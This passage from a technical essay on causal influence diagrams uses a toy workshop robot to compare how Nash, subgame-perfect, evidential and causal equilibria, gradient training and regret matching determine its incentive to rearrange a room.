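If $G$ is positive, the robot has a reason to have the room rearranged. If $G$ is negative, it has a reason to keep the room standard. If $G$ is zero, there is no instrumental control incentive on $S_2$. The formal definition of that incentive covers every optimal policy, and one can extend it to a weaker solution concept by applying the same test to every policy that concept allows.

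### Separate rules and a visible layout

If training can revise both rules together, the natural solution concept is the optimum. At the optimum, the robot rearranges the room, uses the new method again and earns 3. This fixes $q$ at 1 but leaves $r$ undetermined, because the standard layout never occurs in the second shift. The gap therefore lies between 2 and 3, depending on $r$.

If training can improve only one rule at a time, a Nash equilibrium between two agents, one for each decision, that share the total reward is a better fit. The optimum is one such equilibrium, but in others the robot never rearranges the room. Suppose the second agent's rule is to use the ordinary method in either layout. As calculated earlier, the first agent then does best by leaving the room alone, which gives a total reward of 2. The second agent sees only the standard layout, where the ordinary method is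 best, so it can't gain by changing its rule either.

The second rule can be less extreme. Rearranging the room earns $3q$, so leaving it alone is a best response whenever $q$ is at most 2/3. The robot behaves identically in all these equilibria, but the gap is $3q-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. At $q=0$ the robot has a reason to keep the room standard. At $q=1/3$ it has no incentive on $S_2$. At $q=1/2$ the rearranged layout is worth 1.5 in the second shift and the standard layout only 1, so the robot would gain if somebody else rearranged the room. It still leaves the room alone, because it would lose 1 in the first shift by rearranging the room itself. An engineer can't tell these cases apart by watching only normal runs, but could by putting the robot in a rearranged room for its second shift and recording what it does.

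The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept that excludes these equilibria. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' rules also form an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that can be solved independently of the rest. Hammond and colleagues adapted the concept to multi-agent influence diagrams in 2021. In their example, two taxis choose in turn between waiting outside an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. In one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to wait at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, so the first goes to the cheap one. But if the first taxi did take the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap one and only 2 at the expensive one. Its policy amounts to a threat that it would have no reason to carry out. The game has three Nash equilibria in deterministic policies, and only one is subgame perfect.

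In the workshop, the second decision and its reward form a subgame, with one version for each layout. The best rule for the second decision is to use the method that fits, so $q=1$ and $r=0$. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore the policy that the backward solution finds. It earns 3, and its gap is exactly 2.

The second rule can remain bad in the rearranged layout even though nobody in the workshop is making threats. If that layout never occurs, it provides no training data, so training leaves the rule for it unchanged. Exploration can correct this. Its counterpart in game theory is the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which each policy remains a best response when the other agents make rare mistakes. If the robot sometimes uses the new method by accident in the first shift, the rearranged layout occurs, and only $q=1$ is a best response to it.

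The correction may be slow, however. If accidents happen in one of every thousand first shifts, raising $q$ from 0 to 1 adds only 0.003 to the expected total, although it adds 3 whenever the robot finds the room rearranged. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues distinguish measuring a gain before the run from measuring it within the situation, and argue that the first suits AI agents better. With the first measure, an engineer who stops training once the expected gains become tiny may accept a rule that is badly wrong in rare situations.

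### A hidden layout

If the robot can't see $S_2$, the second rule is a single probability of using the new method. Using the ordinary method twice (total 2) and using the new method twice (total 3) are both Nash equilibria, because changing only one action doesn't raise the total. In a third equilibrium, the robot uses the new method with probability 1/4 in the first shift and 1/2 in the second, for an expected total of 1.5, but this equilibrium is unstable under small changes to the rules.

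Subgame perfection doesn't select between the first two, because each rule is relevant to the other and so the second decision no longer forms a subgame of its own. Allowing for rare mistakes doesn't select between them either. If the robot uses the new method in the first shift with probability $x$, the new method earns $3x$ in the second shift and the ordinary method earns $1-x$, so the ordinary method stays best until $x$ exceeds 1/4. Similarly, the ordinary method stays best in the first shift until the robot uses the new method more than half the time in the second. With an exploration rate of 10%, a robot that starts with the ordinary method in both shifts will keep using it.

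The two equilibria give opposite incentives. A robot that uses the new method twice has a gap of 3, and one that uses the ordinary method twice has a gap of −1. The worse equilibrium can also be worse by any amount, as Tewolde and colleagues show in a similar example by increasing the better payoff without limit. If the new method earned 300 in the rearranged room, using the ordinary method twice would still be an equilibrium, although a lower rate of mistakes would be enough to upset it.

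### Reconsidering one act or every act

Now give the robot a shared rule. As before, $p$ is the probability of the new method in the standard layout, and $q$ is its probability in the rearranged one. With probability $p$, the robot rearranges the room in the first shift, earns nothing, and then earns $3q$ on average. With probability $1-p$, it earns 1, faces the standard layout again and earns another 1 with probability $1-p$. The expected total is

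$$V(p,q)=3pq+(1-p)(2-p).$$

For any $p$ above 0, this total is highest at $q=1$, where it equals $2+p^2$. The optimum is therefore $p=q=1$, with a total of 3. Its gap is also 3, larger than the subgame-perfect equilibrium's gap of 2, because this shared rule would use the new method in a standard room and earn nothing there.

To be sure of finding the optimum, one has to revise $p$ and $q$ together. Game theorists also study weaker *multi-self equilibria*, in which the agent reconsiders its behaviour at one information set at a time and takes its behaviour at the others as given. For an agent that can face the same information set twice in a run, it isn't obvious what reconsidering should mean. Two answers come from rival theories of rational choice:

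- **Causal decision theory** counts only what the present act brings about. The agent asks whether it would gain by changing this one act while following its rule on every other occasion.
- **Evidential decision theory** treats the present act as evidence of what the agent does whenever it is in the same situation. The agent asks whether it would gain by changing every act at that information set.

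*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines each theory with a way of forming beliefs about the current point in the run. In the causal version, the agent weights each occasion by how often it occurs, so a robot that sees the standard layout assigns the first shift a probability of $1/(2-p)$. In the evidential version, the agent weights each whole run by its probability, given that the run reaches the information set at least once.

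Suppose $p=0$, so the robot always uses the ordinary method in the standard layout and sees that layout in both shifts. It earns 2. Using the new method once, in the first shift, would change the total to $3q$, a gain of $3q-2$. Using it once, in the second shift, would lose 1. The robot can't tell the shifts apart and each is equally likely, so its expected gain from switching is proportional to the sum of these changes, $3q-3$. This is never positive, so leaving the room alone is a causal equilibrium for every $q$.

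In the evidential version, the robot considers using the new method every time it sees the standard layout. It would then use the new method there only once, because the room would be rearranged before the second shift. The robot would avoid the loss of 1, and its total would be $3q$, compared with 2 for leaving the room alone. Leaving the room alone is therefore an evidential equilibrium only if $q$ is at most 2/3. Values of $p$ between 0 and 1 don't affect this limit, because $V$ is convex in $p$ and so is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

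| $q$ | Change one act, first shift | Change one act, second shift | Sum | Change every act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

At $q=1$ the causal calculation is an exact tie, although changing every act would raise the total from 2 to 3.

The only other equilibrium of either kind is the optimum. If $p$ is above 0, the rearranged layout sometimes occurs, so $q$ has to be 1. Increasing $p$ then always helps. This fits a general result, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to earlier work, that every optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. For agents that are never absent-minded, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

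When the robot leaves the room alone, the gap is again $3q-1$. It ranges from −1 to 1 across the evidential equilibria and from −1 to 2 across the causal ones. At the top of the causal range, a rearranged room would be worth 2 more in the second shift, and the robot would lose only 1 by rearranging it. The robot still leaves the room alone because it might try to rearrange it in the wrong shift.

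### Where training stops

The causal equilibrium is the solution concept that best describes gradient-based training. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a strategy is a causal equilibrium exactly when it is a first-order optimum (or stationary point) of expected utility.

The link comes from what happens when an action becomes slightly more likely at every visit to an information set. The chance that this alters two acts in the same run is tiny compared with the chance that it alters one, so to first order the effect is the sum of the single changes. In the workshop, the slope of $V$ in $p$ is

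$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p}=3q+2p-3.$$

At $p=0$ this is $3q-3$, the same sum as before. The slope in $q$ is $3p$, which is zero when the room is never rearranged.

Training can therefore end at a causal equilibrium that isn't an evidential one. Suppose it moves $p$ and $q$ in small steps proportional to these slopes and keeps both between 0 and 1. Where it ends depends on where it starts:

| Start | End | Total at the end |
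|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ | $p=1$, $q=1$ | 3 |
| $p=0.2$, $q=0.8$ | $p=1$, $q=1$ | 3 |
| $p=0.2$, $q=0.7$ | $p=0$, $q\approx 0.84$ | 2 |
| $p=0.2$, $q=0.5$ | $p=0$, $q\approx 0.55$ | 2 |

In the first two rows, $p$ falls at first, but $q$ rises fast enough to make rearranging worthwhile before $p$ reaches 0. In the other two rows, $p$ reaches 0 first, after which the robot no longer sees the rearranged layout and $q$ stops changing. In the third row, always using the new method in the standard layout would earn 3 × 0.84 = 2.52, but every small step toward doing so lowers the total. A neural network changes its probabilities indirectly, so the boundary between good and bad starting points would lie elsewhere.

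Every point with $p=0$ and $q$ below 1 is a local optimum. The point $p=0$, $q=1$ is not, because any small increase in $p$ raises the total to $2+p^2$. It is still a causal equilibrium, because the slope there is zero. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent must take two different actions at the same information set to earn 5. If it takes neither, switching to one of them at a single decision earns nothing, but giving both a small probability would raise its expected payoff.

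Causal equilibria are also easier to compute than the optimum, but finding one to very high precision is complete for CLS, a class of continuous local-search problems with no known efficient algorithm. Tewolde and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that an efficient algorithm exists for a single agent and modest precision.

### Several copies of one network

One can also view a shared rule as the common strategy of a team. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study games in which every player receives the same payoff and some players are interchangeable. They prove that if interchangeable players use the same strategy, and no small change that keeps their strategies the same raises the payoff, then the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, however large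 the change.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let every interchangeable player shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ to it. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that several change is at most roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from several players switching at once. The joint change then raises the payoff, so the original strategies were not a local optimum.

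The workshop's two shifts are not interchangeable, but players are if a designer fixes their strategies before chance assigns their roles. Suppose the owner runs two copies of the robot's network, and a coin decides which copy works first. At the end point $p=0$, $q\approx0.84$, the theorem implies that retraining one copy can't raise the expected total. If that copy used the new method in the standard layout, it would raise the total by about 0.52 when it worked first and lower it by 1 when it worked second. To do better, both copies would have to change. Emmons and colleagues likewise conclude that once reinforcement learning with shared parameters has reached a local optimum, updating one agent's parameters can't improve the team's payoff.

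Their second theorem concerns teams whose members may come to differ. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, a local optimum among identical strategies is still a local optimum among all strategies only if it is deterministic. In their example, two taxis each drive either to homes or to workplaces, and the payoff is 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. The best identical strategy is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. But if one taxi starts to favour workplaces, the team earns more if the other drives to the homes.

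The same happens in the version of the workshop where the new method also earns 3 in the standard layout in the second shift. In that version, the best shared rule is random and earns 3.125. If one copy instead always uses the ordinary method in the standard layout and the other always uses the new one, they earn 4 when the copy using the ordinary method starts and 3 when the other starts, which averages 3.5.

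To estimate how common this is, Emmons and colleagues generated games with 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best identical strategy they found randomized between actions, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs require everyone to choose the same action, the best identical strategy they found was always deterministic. The proof of the first theorem assumes that a policy can move a very small probability onto a single action, so it doesn't cover policies that can't, such as one that outputs the mean of a bell curve.

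### How well algorithms find equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues also compared algorithms on the 61 test problems of their 2026 paper, some of which have millions of decision points and outcomes. The problems cover tests of an agent in simulation, searches under privacy rules, and random decision trees. They mainly compared gradient descent with regret matching, a method from game-playing programs that has no learning rate to tune. At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture of actions, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

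| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial global solver | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Each method except Gurobi started from 12 random points, and the reported results are medians. Most runs had a four-hour limit. AMSGrad had an advantage because it was tried with 27 different settings and the best was kept for each problem. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching+ took 7 minutes to reach the same value.

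Gurobi proves its answer optimal if it finishes, and on the problems they list where it did, the other methods also found an optimal strategy. This is encouraging, but those problems were small. On a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had a strategy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while regret matching+ reached 0.65 and gradient descent 0.55. They also constructed a problem in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods converge to a stationary point that is arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

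In the workshop, the choice of algorithm can determine whether the robot rearranges the room, even with the same graph, payoffs and solution concept. When basic regret matching starts at $p=q=1/2$, the slope in $p$ is −0.5, so the ordinary method has the only positive total in the standard layout, while the new method has the only positive total in the rearranged one. After one update, the robot has $p=0$ and $q=1$. The two methods then tie in the standard layout, so the totals stop changing and the robot keeps earning 2, whereas small gradient steps from the same start reached 3.

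### When an equilibrium exists

A single agent always has an optimal policy in a finite problem, and therefore also an evidential and a causal equilibrium. With several agents, there may be no Nash equilibrium unless they can coordinate their random choices across decisions. Fox and colleagues give three conditions under which one exists:

- If strategic relevance has no cycles among all the agents' rules, there is an equilibrium in deterministic policies.
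- If every agent has sufficient recall, there is one in which agents may randomize separately at each decision.
- If agents can draw a complete deterministic policy at random before the run, there is always one.

Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the problem with a penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot works only if the choices match. If the goalkeeper dives either way with equal probability, the shooter does best by always aiming at one side, because tossing a coin at each decision often produces a mismatch. But then the goalkeeper should dive to that side, and the shooter should switch to the other, so no pair of policies is stable. An equilibrium would exist if the shooter could toss one coin at the start and remember the result. A causal equilibrium exists in every such game, but an evidential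 one may not exist if a player is absent-minded.

Fox and colleagues note that some Markov games with no fixed end have no Nash equilibrium in memoryless, stationary policies, although one exists if each agent may use a different rule at every step. So if two robots learn alongside each other, a diagram in which each robot uses the same rule at every step may have no Nash equilibrium from which to read their incentives, even when a diagram with a separate rule for each step has one.

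A correlated equilibrium lets different agents coordinate their random choices. A mediator draws a set of recommendations, and no agent can gain by ignoring the one it receives. With the layout hidden, the workshop's owner could toss a coin that the robot sees in both shifts, and recommend the ordinary method twice on heads and the new method twice on tails. Following the coin is an equilibrium and earns 2.5. The gap is −1 on heads and 3 on tails, so the direction of the robot's incentive depends on the coin. Coordination can't raise the total above 3, because when agents share a reward, their expected reward is an average of what deterministic policies earn.

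Coordination can help everyone when interests differ. Fox and colleagues consider a version of the job example in which the applicant signals to the employer at no cost, instead of going to university. If the mediator recommends complete policies at the start, the employer never hires in any correlated equilibrium, and the expected payoffs are 0 for the applicant and 6 for the employer. They also define a version of correlated equilibrium in which the mediator gives each recommendation only when the agent has to act. The mediator can then reveal the right signal only to hard-working applicants, which raises the expected payoffs to 3.5 for the applicant and 6.5 for the employer.

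### Stating the concept in the model

A diagram doesn't show which solution concept its author assumes. In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues make the solution concept part of the model by adding a *rationality relation* for each decision. The relation specifies which decision rules the agent might adopt given the other mechanisms, and there can be more than one because several rules may be equally good. A policy is a rational outcome if it satisfies every relation. The relations can require exact best responses or allow any rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which may suit imperfect training better.

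If the relations require only that each rule be a best response to the others, the workshop robot may leave the room alone even when both decisions belong to one agent. The modeller needs a stronger requirement to get the optimum. A shared rule has one rule node, whose relation could allow only the optimal pair $(p,q)$, or all the pairs that are evidential or causal equilibria.

The choice of relation also changes the arrows of the mechanised graph. The s-reachability test corresponds to subgame perfection, which requires the second rule to be best in both layouts. Under this test, the first rule is not relevant to the second when the robot sees the layout. If the second rule only has to be a best response, it can be anything in a layout that never occurs. The first rule determines which layouts occur, so Hammond and colleagues' test for best responses adds an arrow from the first rule to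 the second. The two rules now form a cycle, which allows the equilibria in which the robot leaves the room alone.

When a solution concept allows several outcomes, a question about the model may have several answers. In the earlier example of the worker and the hiring algorithm, Hammond and colleagues calculate that if someone forces the worker to go to university and the algorithm can't adapt, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 in some equilibria and −1.5 in others. One can still ask what is true in every equilibrium. In the workshop with separate rules and a visible layout, the robot has a reason to have the room rearranged in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not in every Nash equilibrium.

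The table below covers the original payoffs. The third column shows whether the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on $S_2$ for the first decision. This depends only on the arrows and on whose utility $R_2$ is, while the last two columns also depend on the solution.

| Representation | Solution concept | Graph permits an incentive on $S_2$ | First shift and total | Layout gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
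| Separate agents, own rewards | Nash | no | leaves the room alone, 2 | no incentive, since $R_2$ doesn't count for $D_1$ |
| Separate rules, shared total, layout visible | optimum | yes | rearranges, 3 | 2 to 3 |
| | subgame perfect | yes | rearranges, 3 | 2 |
| | Nash, one agent per decision | yes | rearranges, 3 | 2 to 3 |
| | | | or leaves alone, 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Separate rules, shared total, layout hidden | optimum | yes | rearranges, 3 | 3 |
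| | deterministic Nash, one agent per decision | yes | rearranges, 3 | 3 |
| | | | or leaves alone, 2 | −1 |
| Shared rule, total reward, layout visible | optimum | yes | rearranges, 3 | 3 |
| | evidential equilibrium | yes | rearranges, 3 | 3 |
| | | | or leaves alone, 2 | −1 to 1 |
| | causal equilibrium | yes | rearranges, 3 | 3 |
| | | | or leaves alone, 2 | −1 to 2 |
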